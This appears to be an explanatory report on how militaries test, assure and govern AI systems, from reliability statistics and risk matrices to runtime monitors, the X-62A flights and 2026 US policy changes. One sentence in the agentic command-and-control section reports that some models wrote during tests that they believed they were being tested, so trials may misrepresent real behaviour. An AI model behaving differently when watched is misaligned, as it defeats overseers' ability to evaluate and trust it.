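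(1 − *p*)*ⁿ* + *np*(1 − *p*)*ⁿ*⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

Showing with 95% confidence that an aid fails less than 1% of the time takes 299 test flights if there are no failures, 473 if there is one, and 628 if there are two. Testers should decide how many failures to permit before they start. If they stop after 299 flights without a failure but continue to 473 when there has been one, an aid with a 1% failure rate gets two chances to pass. It will then pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

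### What the formula assumes

The calculation treats each trial as independent. Suppose testers fly 300 approaches in 30 batches, and the ten flights in each batch share the same weather, route and type of aircraft. If each batch succeeds or fails as a whole, the testers have only 30 independent results, which rule out failure rates above about 9.5% rather than 1%. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites earlier work in which smaller departures from independence also had a significant effect on conclusions about reliability.

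The trials must also include the conditions of use in the right proportions. Suppose the aid always fails when the enemy switches on a certain jammer, and the jammer is on during one test flight in 1,000. The aid still has a 74% chance of passing the 299-flight test, but it will fail every night if the enemy starts using the jammer nightly.

Finally, the system must stay the same throughout. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) makes this a condition for using test results to support a reliability claim. If developers correct the software after a failure, the 473-trial calculation no longer applies, because the earlier flights tested a different version. The correction probably helped, but it may have introduced a worse fault, so strictly the count of trials restarts at zero.

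### Failure rates too low to test

Two papers from 1993 argued that testing alone can't demonstrate the very low failure rates that some software needs. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that is allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that limit, the system would fail about once in 10 billion hours, so observing one failure would take about 1.1 million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

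Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, looked for ways around this, such as extrapolating from the faults developers had already fixed. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first correction to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 corrections, but the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

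Developers might instead have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version failed independently once in a million runs, at least two would fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than they would expect if the versions failed independently. Testers would need about as much time to show that shared failures are rare enough as to test the whole system.

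Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion. They imagined an observer with no prior reason to favour one failure rate over another. If a system has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, this observer should believe that:

chance of surviving another *t* hours = *t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one and a 10% chance of running another 9,000.

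They also found diminishing returns in test data from a command-and-control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total running time rose almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Testing finds frequent faults early, so developers are left looking for rare ones. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

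Testing is still useful despite these arguments. Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civilian ones, because forces accept some risk of malfunction in exchange for better protection from the enemy. Testers can show that a decision aid errs less than once in 1,000 uses. Proving safety by testing is hardest for a system that makes many decisions, any of which could kill. A missile battery that decided ten times a second whether to fire would make 864,000 decisions a day. If one in a million of those was a mistaken decision to fire, the battery would fire by mistake about six times a week.

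In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) still held to the main message of their earlier work but denied having set a fixed numerical limit. How much anyone can show depends on the system and the evidence available. Some designs also require less reliability from their software. Under British guidelines in the early 1990s, designers of nuclear plants had to assume that safety software would fail at least once in 10,000 demands, and to add separate protection if they needed a lower failure rate.

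*Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018) notes that the US military already fields systems containing explosives after analyses put the chance of a catastrophic failure below one in a million or one in 10 million. No practical number of trials could confirm probabilities that low. The precedent is only partly reassuring for AI. Engineers can often build hardware to withstand more heat or shock than it will meet in service, but they have no equivalent safety margin for a network that might misread an unfamiliar image.

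### Using what is already known

The formula requires 299 trials whether engineers spent ten years checking a system or finished it last night. Bayesian statistics can take the difference into account by starting with the odds that a system is good and updating them after each trial:

odds after *n* successes = odds before × ((1 − failure rate if good) ÷ (1 − failure rate if bad))*ⁿ*

Suppose the air base needs a failure rate below 1%, and engineers already have some confidence that their aid fails no more than once in 10,000 flights. To be cautious, they assume that if they are wrong, the aid's failure rate is just over 1%, the unacceptable rate that testing is least likely to expose. They want to be 95% confident that the aid meets the requirement.

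| Confidence before testing | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 90% | 76 |
| 50% | 296 |
| 10% | 517 |

A strong reason to trust the design reduces the testing required by about three-quarters, but if the reason is weak, this method requires more testing than the ordinary formula.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this kind of cautious calculation to self-driving cars. Under the ordinary formula, the cars must drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are as safe as human drivers. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million miles, while one who is 10% confident of this needs 476 million.

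The prior confidence needs a source other than the test, and Littlewood and Strigini show how little a short test can add to it. In one of their examples, an observer concludes after 1,000 hours of perfect running that a system has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. For that, the observer must have put the chance at about 46% before the test.

A contractor's record could justify some confidence. If a development method has succeeded on all *n* previous projects, and nobody knew beforehand how good it was, Littlewood and Strigini estimate the chance that the next project will succeed as (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). A contractor would therefore need eight successes and no failures to justify 90% confidence. A project counts as a success only if its system achieved the very low failure rate, which usually takes years of service to establish. The new project must also resemble the old ones, and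 engineers have no accepted measure of similarity for software.

Zhao and colleagues suggest a more promising source of confidence, a simple safety mechanism that engineers can check by conventional methods and that can stop the vehicle if the AI goes wrong. But a strong prior belief can also increase the testing needed after a failure. After one death, an ordinary Bayesian calculation that treats all failure rates as equally plausible needs 1.15 billion miles to support a limit of about four deaths per billion miles. The cautious method, starting from 90% confidence, needs 3.88 billion because it allows for the possibility that the cars, if they are good at all, are almost perfect, which would make a death much stronger evidence that they are bad.

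### Why AI makes testing harder

Developers often update AI software, and it is then unclear how much the old evidence still applies. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven the necessary 69 million miles and then receives new software. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the car needs no more testing. If the assessor is 99% confident, it needs another 19 million miles, and if only 80% confident, another 170 million. The last figure is more than the original version needed, because the assessor had strong grounds for believing that the original was very safe but believes only that the update is probably no worse.

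Some systems could also change without an update. The Defense Department's guidebook describes a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces, which might include a brown field it later has to cross. A system that keeps learning may also forget how to handle rare but important situations. Its test results then apply only to the system as it was when tested. The guidebook notes that such systems are not yet widespread. Freezing the software would make the old results easier to rely on, but the system could no longer adapt to the enemy.

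The guidebook estimates that an autonomous system could easily face billions or trillions of combinations of weather, terrain, bystanders, friendly forces, enemy actions and other conditions. Thirty yes-or-no conditions are enough to produce about a billion combinations.

If testers could draw flights at random from the conditions of use, 299 trials would be enough however many combinations existed, just as a pollster can sample a large country with about as many people as a small one. But Sparrow and colleagues point out that nobody knows how often each combination will occur in use, even without an enemy. Testers therefore have no correct list to draw from.

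The guidebook recommends choosing tests to learn as much as possible from each one. For 30 yes-or-no conditions, eight well-chosen tests can cover every combination of settings for any two conditions. This is an efficient way to find a fault that appears only in darkness with jamming, but it might miss one that also requires rain. The tests also aren't a random sample of the conditions of use, so eight successes do not establish a failure rate. A test programme needs some trials that search for faults and others that estimate how often the system fails.

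Results also vary with the person using the aid. If three defenders each handle 100 aircraft with it, the testers have 300 results, but from only three people. Those results are little evidence of how it would work for a tired defender, a new recruit, or someone who has used it for a year and stopped checking it. The team's failure rate can change as its members gain or lose trust in the aid, even if the software stays the same.

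Sparrow and colleagues warn that machines running the same software could all fail in the same way at the same time. If 100 drones each have a 1% chance of failing on a mission, a commander might lose about one per mission if they fail independently, or all 100 on one mission in 100 if they always fail together. The average loss is the same, but a plan that can absorb the loss of one drone per mission may not survive the loss of all 100 at once.

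### Agents for command and control

In June 2026 the US Defense Department launched Agent Network, which is meant to use AI agents to scan intelligence and present commanders with options, and promised to test it rigorously. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examined whether existing methods could support such a promise. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and identified eight assumptions behind the practices, all of which they argue are weakened by AI agents.

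One assumption behind the 299-trial formula is that trials are independent. An agent may produce different plans from identical information because its early choices affect its later ones, but the trials are still independent if each starts afresh. If the agent remembers earlier trials, a mistake in one can affect the next. Testers could erase its memory between trials, but they would then be testing an agent without the memories it will have in use.

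An agent's memory also makes test evidence go out of date unnoticed. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that tracks ships at sea as one officer relieves another. It passes on its own guesses along with the observations, and the new officer can't tell them apart. The accumulated guesses change how the agent behaves, but the software version stays the same, so nothing prompts anyone to test it again.

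Existing methods also assume that a person can supervise the system. If officers approve nearly every recommendation, the agent may be excellent or the officers may have stopped checking. Richard and colleagues recommend recording when officers reject recommendations, and why.

Trials may also be a poor sample of an AI model's behavior if the model can distinguish a test from real use. During tests, some models have written that they thought they were being tested.

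Richard and colleagues argue mostly from how agents work and ran no experiments of their own. They also relied on public documents, so they may have missed classified programmes that have solved some of these problems. They conclude that testing can't support a broad claim that an agent is safe for command and control, but that with mature methods it could support narrower claims. For example, "this agent proposes supply routes within one area and cannot issue orders" is much easier to test than "this agent supports the commander reliably".

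### What simulation adds

Simulation can run far more trials than live testing. By 2020 the self-driving car company Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and simulated more than 10 billion. A simulator can also recreate events that would be too dangerous, expensive or secret to stage for real, such as a friendly aircraft flying home through a missile attack. The guidebook recommends simulation for finding faults early and for exploring many more conditions than testers could create on a range.

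A million simulated flights without a mistake would show, with 95% confidence, that the aid fails less than about three times in a million *in the simulator*. To apply this to real flights, testers have to know how often the simulator gives the wrong result:

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + rate at which simulation and reality disagree

Suppose testers fly 299 real approaches, reproduce each one in the simulator, and get the same result every time. By the original formula, they can be 95% confident that simulated and real results differ on fewer than 1% of flights. The limit on the real failure rate is therefore still about 1%, despite the million simulated flights. If the aid made no mistakes on the 299 real flights, testers could have set the same limit from those flights alone.

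Simulation can support a stronger claim only if testers have other grounds for believing it is accurate. They may have good grounds for trusting a simulated flight path, which follows well-understood physics, but weaker grounds for trusting a simulated enemy. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, and that doubt had shifted to the test equipment and the method used to judge which answers are correct. If the simulator and the aid are built on the same mistaken assumption about how hostile aircraft behave, the aid will score well because of the mistake.

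The guidebook warns of this "reality gap" and treats simulation as a complement to live testing, not a replacement. It recommends running large batches of simple simulations to find where a system's performance begins to break down, then using more realistic and expensive tests there. Testers learn little more from conditions in which the system always succeeds or always fails. If live results differ from the simulated ones, engineers should find and correct the error in the simulator, then rerun the earlier simulations. Testers should compare the spread of results as well as the average, because a simulator could match the average miss distance but leave out the occasional very bad miss.

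The guidebook also favors simulators that the government owns and runs independently of the developer. A contractor who controlled both the aid and the simulator could adjust each to suit the other, even unintentionally.

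## How is risk managed when its probability is unknown?

Testing can bound some failure rates, but it can't give the probability of an enemy trick that nobody has tried. Tate, quoted by the Naval Postgraduate School, argues that armed forces must either field AI systems of unknown trustworthiness or do only what they have the evidence to justify. Engineers can make this choice easier by limiting the harm a system does when it is wrong, but the usual American procedure starts with an estimate of probability.

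### The risk matrix

That procedure comes from the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard better known as MIL-STD-882E. Engineers list a system's hazards, meaning conditions that could lead to accidental death, injury or damage. They grade each possible accident by severity and probability, then look up the risk level:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
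|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

An accident is catastrophic if it could kill someone or cost at least $10 million, so shooting down a friendly aircraft is catastrophic. The original air-base aid labelled 5% of friendly aircraft "hostile". At a base where 40 friendly aircraft land each day, that is about two wrong labels a day. If the defenders fired on every aircraft labelled "hostile", the accident would be frequent and the risk high.

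Enemy drones that imitate friendly aircraft are harder to grade because nobody has data on them. Under the standard, assessors should preferably use representative figures, but must rely on verbal descriptions when they have none. "Occasional" means likely to happen sometime in the life of the system, and "remote" means unlikely but possible. Assessors might disagree about which applies, and the matrix would rate the risk as high if they chose "occasional" and serious if they chose "remote".

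The categories are also very broad. "Improbable" generally means less than one in a million. According to slides on an earlier edition, from a National Defense Industrial Association conference, a committee took this figure from munitions work, where it had seemed unapproachably low. There were too few levels for each to cover only a factor of ten, so "remote" covered everything from one in 1,000 to one in a million. Showing that a risk is below the top of that range would take about 3,000 test flights without a mistake, while showing that it is below the bottom would take about three million. The severity categories are broad too, since the matrix counts both the loss of a single pilot and the loss of a full airliner as catastrophic.

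Once engineers have graded a risk, the standard lists ways to reduce it, from most to least effective:

1. Choose a design that removes the hazard.
2. Change the design to make the accident less likely or less severe.
3. Add a device that interrupts the accident.
4. Add a warning.
5. Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

For accidents that could kill people, engineers should avoid relying on the last group alone, which includes telling the defenders to check each label. A lock that stops the launcher from firing into the corridor that returning aircraft use belongs in the third group.

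### Who may accept the risk

Someone must accept any remaining risk before the military exposes people to it. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), an instruction on engineering, assigns this decision by risk level. The programme manager can accept low and medium risks. A programme executive officer, who oversees several programmes, decides on serious risks, and the service's top acquisition official decides on high risks. A user representative must formally agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk.

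The risk level determines whose agreement is needed to accept a risk, which creates a temptation to understate its probability. If an assessor calls a fatal accident "improbable" instead of "remote", the risk drops from serious to medium. The programme manager, who is also responsible for cost and schedule, can then accept it without the users' formal agreement. Forbes (2016) lists improper changes to the matrix and inconsistent risk acceptance among the main faults found in reviews of US Air Force programmes.

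According to other National Defense Industrial Association conference slides, acceptance of a risk is valid only for a given configuration, way of operating and environment. If the air base installs new software, or moves the aid to a coast with heavy civilian traffic, somebody should assess and accept the risk again.

### Grading software by its control

The standard treats software differently because the probability that a software function will fail is "difficult at best" to determine. It asks how severe an accident could be and how much control the software has, then requires more work as control rises. This is what it requires when an accident could kill:

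| Category | What the software does | Work required |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Controls dangerous equipment, with no opportunity for a safe intervention | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth |
| Semi-autonomous | Leaves time for an independent safety mechanism to act, or shows information on which an operator must act at once | The same |
| Redundant fault-tolerant | Issues commands that something or someone else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | The same, except for the code |
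| Influential | Informs decisions, but the operator need not act to avoid an accident | Analyse requirements and architecture; test safety in depth |
| No safety impact | Neither controls dangerous equipment nor provides safety information | None |

The air-base aid can't fire, but its users have only 20 seconds to act on what it shows. It arguably belongs in the second category, and would then require as much work as a fully autonomous weapon. Several independent checks might move it to the third category.

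Under the standard, developers who skip the required work can't assume that the software is safe. For software in the top two categories that could kill someone, skipping the work counts as a high risk. The programme manager must then decide whether to pay for the work or ask the service's top acquisition official to accept that risk.

This method avoids inventing a failure rate, but it assumes that careful work leads to safe software, which is a weaker assumption for AI. Engineers can read every line of a neural network's code and learn little about how it will label an unfamiliar drone, because its behaviour depends on millions of numbers learned from data. In a 2023 conference talk, Green pointed out that MIL-STD-882E contained no guidance on AI or machine learning.

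The department has since amended the standard but does not seem to have replaced it. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) describes Change 1, issued in September 2023, which added harm to civilians to what engineers must consider. The plan behind the change called for safety reviews to cover features such as a way to abort a weapon after launch. A working group also looked for a civilian standard to replace the department's. It identified 31 candidates and found only one worth a full evaluation, then rejected it, partly because it didn't require anyone to approve a risk before people were exposed to it.

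*MIL-STD-882E* (DeLuca and Vega, October 2024) reported that experts had found 62 gaps in the standard and that a new edition, 882F, would follow if officials approved it. In mid-2026, GlobalSpec's standards index entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), still listed Change 1 of 882E as the current version. Safety rules that the Department of the Air Force (2026) issued in May for one of its test complexes also refer to Change 1.

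### An assurance case for the air-base aid

An assurance case sets out the reasons for believing a system is acceptable, so that others can examine them. The Department of Defense's testing guidebook recommends starting with a claim about the whole system, breaking it into smaller claims, and supporting each with evidence and an argument. Developers should also look for "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false even if the evidence for it is sound.

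For an improved version of the air-base aid, the main claim might be that defenders who use it at this base will very rarely fire on a friendly aircraft. It could rest on four smaller claims, with invented evidence:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The aid labels fewer than 1% of friendly aircraft "hostile" | 299 test flights without a mistake |
| The test flights resemble flights at this base | A comparison of routes, weather and aircraft types |
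| Defenders check a second sensor before firing | They did so in all 60 exercise engagements |
| The second sensor catches the aid's mistakes | It wrongly rejects only 2% of friendly aircraft, and a different company built it |

If the two devices fail independently, both will be wrong about at most one in 5,000 friendly aircraft (0.01 × 0.02). But the fourth claim is weak, because buying the second sensor from a different manufacturer doesn't make it independent if both devices depend on the aircraft's transponder.

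Suppose one friendly aircraft in 200 returns with a failed transponder, and both devices then classify it as hostile. Their individual error rates could still be 1% and 2%, but both would now be wrong about at least one aircraft in 200, which is 25 times the original estimate of one in 5,000. This is close to what happened to the Tornado in 2003, when neither identification signal worked.

The base could fix the argument by adding a check that doesn't use the transponder, such as a camera. It could instead narrow the claim to aircraft whose transponders worked at takeoff, but a transponder can also fail in flight. Writing down the argument makes the weakness easier to find, because a reviewer can ask what the two sensors have in common, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will ask. The guidebook also warns that assurance cases take a lot of time, can become too intricate to manage, and don't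 easily yield an overall level of confidence.

### Do assurance cases invite confirmation bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), objects that people trying to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't, which psychologists call confirmation bias. She thinks engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe.

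In September 2006 a British Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in flight, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a safety case, an assurance case about safety, completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed the danger. A widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown for 30 years, had undermined the work.

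Haddon-Cave still recommended keeping safety cases, but he wanted them to be shorter, easier to understand, and renamed "risk cases" so that their authors would concentrate on what could go wrong. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have proposed a stricter method, *Assurance 2.0*, in which developers must search for defeaters and answer them. The guidebook's advice on defeaters follows the same idea.

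These replies answer only part of Leveson's objection. Developers who choose their own defeaters may choose ones they can easily answer, so a separate team should choose them, preferably one that is not penalized if the system is late. Confirmation bias can also affect the alternatives to assurance cases. An assessor who expects an accident to be "improbable" can write that word in the matrix, whereas an assurance case at least requires a reason that someone else can challenge. The Nimrod case shows that a poor safety case can falsely reassure people, but it does not show whether they would have found the danger without one.

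### Looking for unsafe commands

Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that starts from harm and works backwards. Most older methods ask which part might break. STPA also looks for accidents in which every part works as its designers intended, but the parts or people interact badly. The guidebook describes four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. For the air base, one loss is the death of a friendly crew.
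2. Draw the system as a set of control loops, showing who or what gives each command and what information comes back.
3. Ask how each command could be unsafe.
4. Work out why someone or something might give it.

The third step considers four kinds of unsafe command. For an order to fire, they could be:

| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives the order when it is needed | Defenders hold fire on a bomber labelled "friendly" |
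| Someone gives it when it is dangerous | Defenders fire on a returning jet labelled "hostile" |
| It comes too early, too late or out of sequence | Defenders fire before the pilot's radio reply arrives |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | Defenders keep guiding a missile after they learn that the target is friendly |

In the fourth step, engineers might find that defenders fire too early for reasons that wouldn't appear in the aid's error rate. For example, the radio might be at another desk, or the aid might show a countdown but not that somebody has already called the pilot.

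The loss of the F/A-18 in 2003 involved this kind of problem, because the officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to "ready" didn't realise that they would fire. An analysis of what the "ready" command did in each mode could have revealed the danger. That is easier to see in hindsight, and the analysts would have needed to know that commanders would combine automatic mode with launchers on standby.

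The guidebook gives some evidence that the method finds problems other reviews miss. A team applied STPA before flight tests of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, when the aircraft had already been through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes. The team found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. Some procedures for handing control between the software and a person were ambiguous, and the manoeuvre meant to make that handover safe might itself have been dangerous.

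The case that turned up fifty new issues had no comparison group. A fresh team of experts might have found many of them by a different method, and nobody knows how many would have caused an accident. According to the guidebook, the quality of the results also varies widely with the analysts' skill. STPA depends on a complete account of who controls what, which is hard to produce when an enemy may interfere or soldiers may invent their own shortcuts.

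STPA doesn't produce a probability, so its results don't fit directly into the standard matrix. An MIT thesis, *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021), proposes a matrix that grades how effective the safeguards are instead of how likely the accident is. Effectiveness is easier to judge than likelihood when the accident has never happened, but a safeguard that works against one cause may do nothing about another that the analysts missed.

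### A simple system that takes over

Runtime assurance puts a simpler, predictable safety mechanism around complex software. The mechanism monitors the system while it operates and takes control if the system approaches a set limit. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system does this while a human pilot is flying. It works regardless of why the aircraft is diving, and engineers can use the same approach with a neural network they don't understand.

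The limit has to leave enough room to recover. If a drone is flying straight towards the edge of its permitted area, the mechanism must start a turn no later than this distance from the edge:

distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (*g* × tangent of the bank angle) + position error

Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. Suppose the drone flies at 100 metres per second, the mechanism needs half a second to react, the drone banks at 60 degrees, and its position estimate may be off by 100 metres. The three terms are 50, 589 and 100 metres, so the turn must begin about 740 metres from the edge.

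This calculation does not include the probability that the AI will make a mistake, because the mechanism should stop the drone however often the AI heads for the edge. The calculation holds only if the mechanism works and the position error is no more than 100 metres. If an enemy feeds the drone a false satellite signal that puts it two kilometres from its true position, the drone may leave the area while the mechanism still registers it as inside.

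Runtime assurance works best when engineers can express the danger as a limit on something sensors can measure, and the system has a safe alternative. A drone can turn for home, but an air-defence battery has no safe alternative, because holding fire to protect a friendly aircraft may let a bomber through. A simple mechanism also can't reliably enforce "do not fire on friendly aircraft", since recognising them is the difficult task the AI was supposed to perform. According to the guidebook, defining the safe limits is a significant challenge even in testing, and the mechanism adds complexity and needs its own checks.

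### The X-62A and its safety pilots

The X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16, shows how these limits can allow testing of software whose failure rate nobody knows. In 2020 an AI agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights, partly with head-on gun attacks that pilots' training rules forbid. The US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, then moved to real aircraft. AI agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022, and in September 2023 one flew it in dogfights against a piloted F-16 over California.

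Safety pilots on board could switch off the AI, and the aircraft had to stay within flight limits and follow training rules. The test team started with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to head-on passes within 2,000 feet. Officials said the safety pilots never had to take over during the dogfights, but didn't disclose who won.

Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. They could work this quickly because the safety of each flight didn't depend on the AI alone. But the flights are very weak evidence that the AI is safe without a pilot. Even 21 flights with unchanged software and no takeovers would have ruled out only takeover rates above about 13% per flight.

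DARPA moved on to a programme for more complex, longer-range fights involving several aircraft, and the Air Force began preparing more F-16s to test autonomous flight with pilots on board. Two prototypes of uncrewed combat aircraft, the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A, made their first flights in August and October 2025. These aircraft have no safety pilot, so their testers have to rely more on remote control, automatic limits and empty airspace. Remote control and empty airspace may not be available in combat.

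### Limiting place, time and target

Commanders can also limit what a weapon can destroy, however its software behaves. Suppose an air-defence battery is allowed to fire automatically for ten minutes, in one sector, with four missiles. If each missile can hit at most one aircraft, the battery can hit no more than four before someone reloads it, even if every decision to fire is wrong.

This kind of limit is useful because it doesn't require a failure rate, but it also weakens the defence against a real attack. If a battery can hit at most four aircraft and 12 bombers arrive, at least eight will get past it. The limit also applies to each battery separately, so 20 batteries with the same faulty software could hit 80 aircraft.

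Limits on place and time depend on the commander knowing who will be there. A sector with no scheduled friendly flights may contain a damaged jet that has left its route, and a road used only by military vehicles in the morning may be full of refugees by the afternoon. Limits on targets are weaker still if the AI has to recognise the target. It can identify a radar transmitter from a fairly simple signal, but if it is limited to attacking armed people, it has to make the kind of judgement that the limit was supposed to make unnecessary.

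### Certifying one task at a time

The guidebook also recommends task-based certification, in which testers approve a system for particular tasks as evidence of its performance builds up. Testers might first certify the air-base aid for piloted aircraft in daylight, then for night flights, and for drones only after separate trials. They would withhold certification for tasks with too little evidence.

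This avoids judging the whole system by one average, but somebody has to recognise when one task ends and another begins. A defender who sees a fast object at dusk may not know whether it is a piloted aircraft or a drone, or whether the daytime certificate still applies. Doing two tasks well separately also doesn't prove that a system can do them together. An aid might identify aircraft well at night without jamming and in daylight with jamming, but fail when jamming occurs at night.

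New software may invalidate some existing certificates. The guidebook suggests *code isolation*, keeping safety-critical software separate so that a change elsewhere needs less testing. A new map colour, for example, shouldn't require another 299 flights. But engineers can misjudge what is critical. If the new colour makes "hostile" labels harder to read, it may change what the defenders do even though the aid is as accurate as before.

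### Starting small and watching

Staged fielding begins where mistakes will do the least harm. The base could first run the aid without showing the defenders its labels, then compare those labels with the true identity of each aircraft that lands. With 40 friendly landings a day, it would have 3,600 results after 90 days. If the aid made no mistakes and the flights were independent, the base could be 95% confident that the aid mislabels fewer than about one friendly aircraft in 1,200.

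The defenders could then see the labels during exercises, and later in real operations with a second check. Each stage provides evidence that the previous one could not. For example, the silent trial measures the aid's mistakes but not whether defenders notice them. None of the stages shows what an enemy will do after studying the aid.

Monitoring needs a rule, set in advance, for when to stop using the aid. Suppose the base accepts a 1% error rate, or about 12 wrong labels a month among 1,200 friendly aircraft. If mistakes are independent, chance alone would produce 24 or more in a month only about once in 55 years at that rate. The base could therefore withdraw the aid when errors reach 24 in a month, without waiting to learn the cause. A lower threshold would detect trouble sooner but cause more false alarms.

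The rule works only if people report mistakes, including harmless ones. *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, from the law firm Wiley, describes a draft proposal that would cover any event in which an AI system causes or could foreseeably cause unintended harm, operates outside its approved limits, or performs materially worse. Both defence staff and contractors could report these events. A wrong label that a defender caught in time would probably count, and such near misses can reveal a fault before anyone dies.

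Monitoring is least useful against rare disasters. Staff at a base can learn from hundreds of harmless wrong labels, but the first mistaken launch may be the accident they wanted to prevent.

### American, British and NATO rules

The main American rule on autonomous weapons covers some of the most dangerous systems but leaves out many that could still kill by mistake. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* dates the rule to 2012 and an update to January 2023. The updated version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), includes a flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs senior officials' approval in addition to ordinary testing. The department also requires weapon controls to show clearly what the operator must do and what the system will do, and to provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

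The air-base aid would probably not need senior review, because a person decides whether to fire, and it might not need review even if the base connected it to the missiles. The directive exempts certain weapons that defend occupied bases against sudden or overwhelming attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they target equipment, not people. Many older air-defence guns and missiles qualify. The exemption is understandable because such attacks leave little time, but a misidentified aircraft may have a crew, and Patriot caused serious harm even though operators supervised it.

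Outsiders can't easily tell how strict the review is. Breaking Defense reported a Pentagon statement that no weapon had been required to undergo it. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria for review, or officials had waived it, which the directive allows for "urgent military need". Later statements were more ambiguous. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss how the process applied to specific weapons.

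The Ministry of Defence published Britain's main rule, Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, in November 2024. It covers AI across defence, so it would apply to the air-base aid whether or not the aid could fire. According to a British teaching card, *What does “trust” mean in relation to AI systems?*, JSP 936 requires suitably qualified staff, systems that operators can understand, and continuous assessment throughout a system's life. Projects must also assess ethical risks. These duties fit well with monitoring and staged fielding, but people must still judge how much understanding is enough and which risks are tolerable.

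The principles NATO members adopted in 2021 are more general. They call for AI that is lawful, explainable, reliable and governable, with people responsible for it and steps to reduce bias. "Governable" comes closest to the methods that limit harm, because it includes being able to detect unintended consequences and switch a system off. Each member has to turn the principles into its own rules, and two allies could follow them yet accept very different risks.

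The American directive is also changing. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* says that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the defence secretary to update it within 90 days and review it every year. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the secretary about the risks of a rapid update. He asked how the department would protect American and allied forces if the new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force (Gallego, 2026). The 90 days ended on 3 September, so a programme that still follows the 2023 text needs to check whether that text is still in force.

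## What changes when commanders and governments want systems quickly?

The memorandum that ordered a new version of the American directive was one of several measures in 2026 meant to get AI to soldiers sooner. Test flights, independent reviews and staged fielding take time, so officials in a hurry may want to shorten or skip them. Whether that is sensible depends on how bad a delay would be, how bad a failure would be, and how likely the system is to fail.

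### The American orders of 2026

In a six-page AI strategy memo of 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the US Defense Department, whose newer name is the Department of War, to become an "AI-first" force (Department of War, 2026). He declared that "speed wins" and told staff to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". Alignment means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend.

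The strategy creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that doesn't come from a statute. It lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, along with obstacles to contracting, hiring and data sharing. In a speech that month, reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said that these barriers "are now treated as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". The board can't waive the operational and live-fire testing that Congress has written into law, but it could waive requirements for senior review of autonomous weapons and rules on who may accept a risk where these are the department's own policy, as they largely are.

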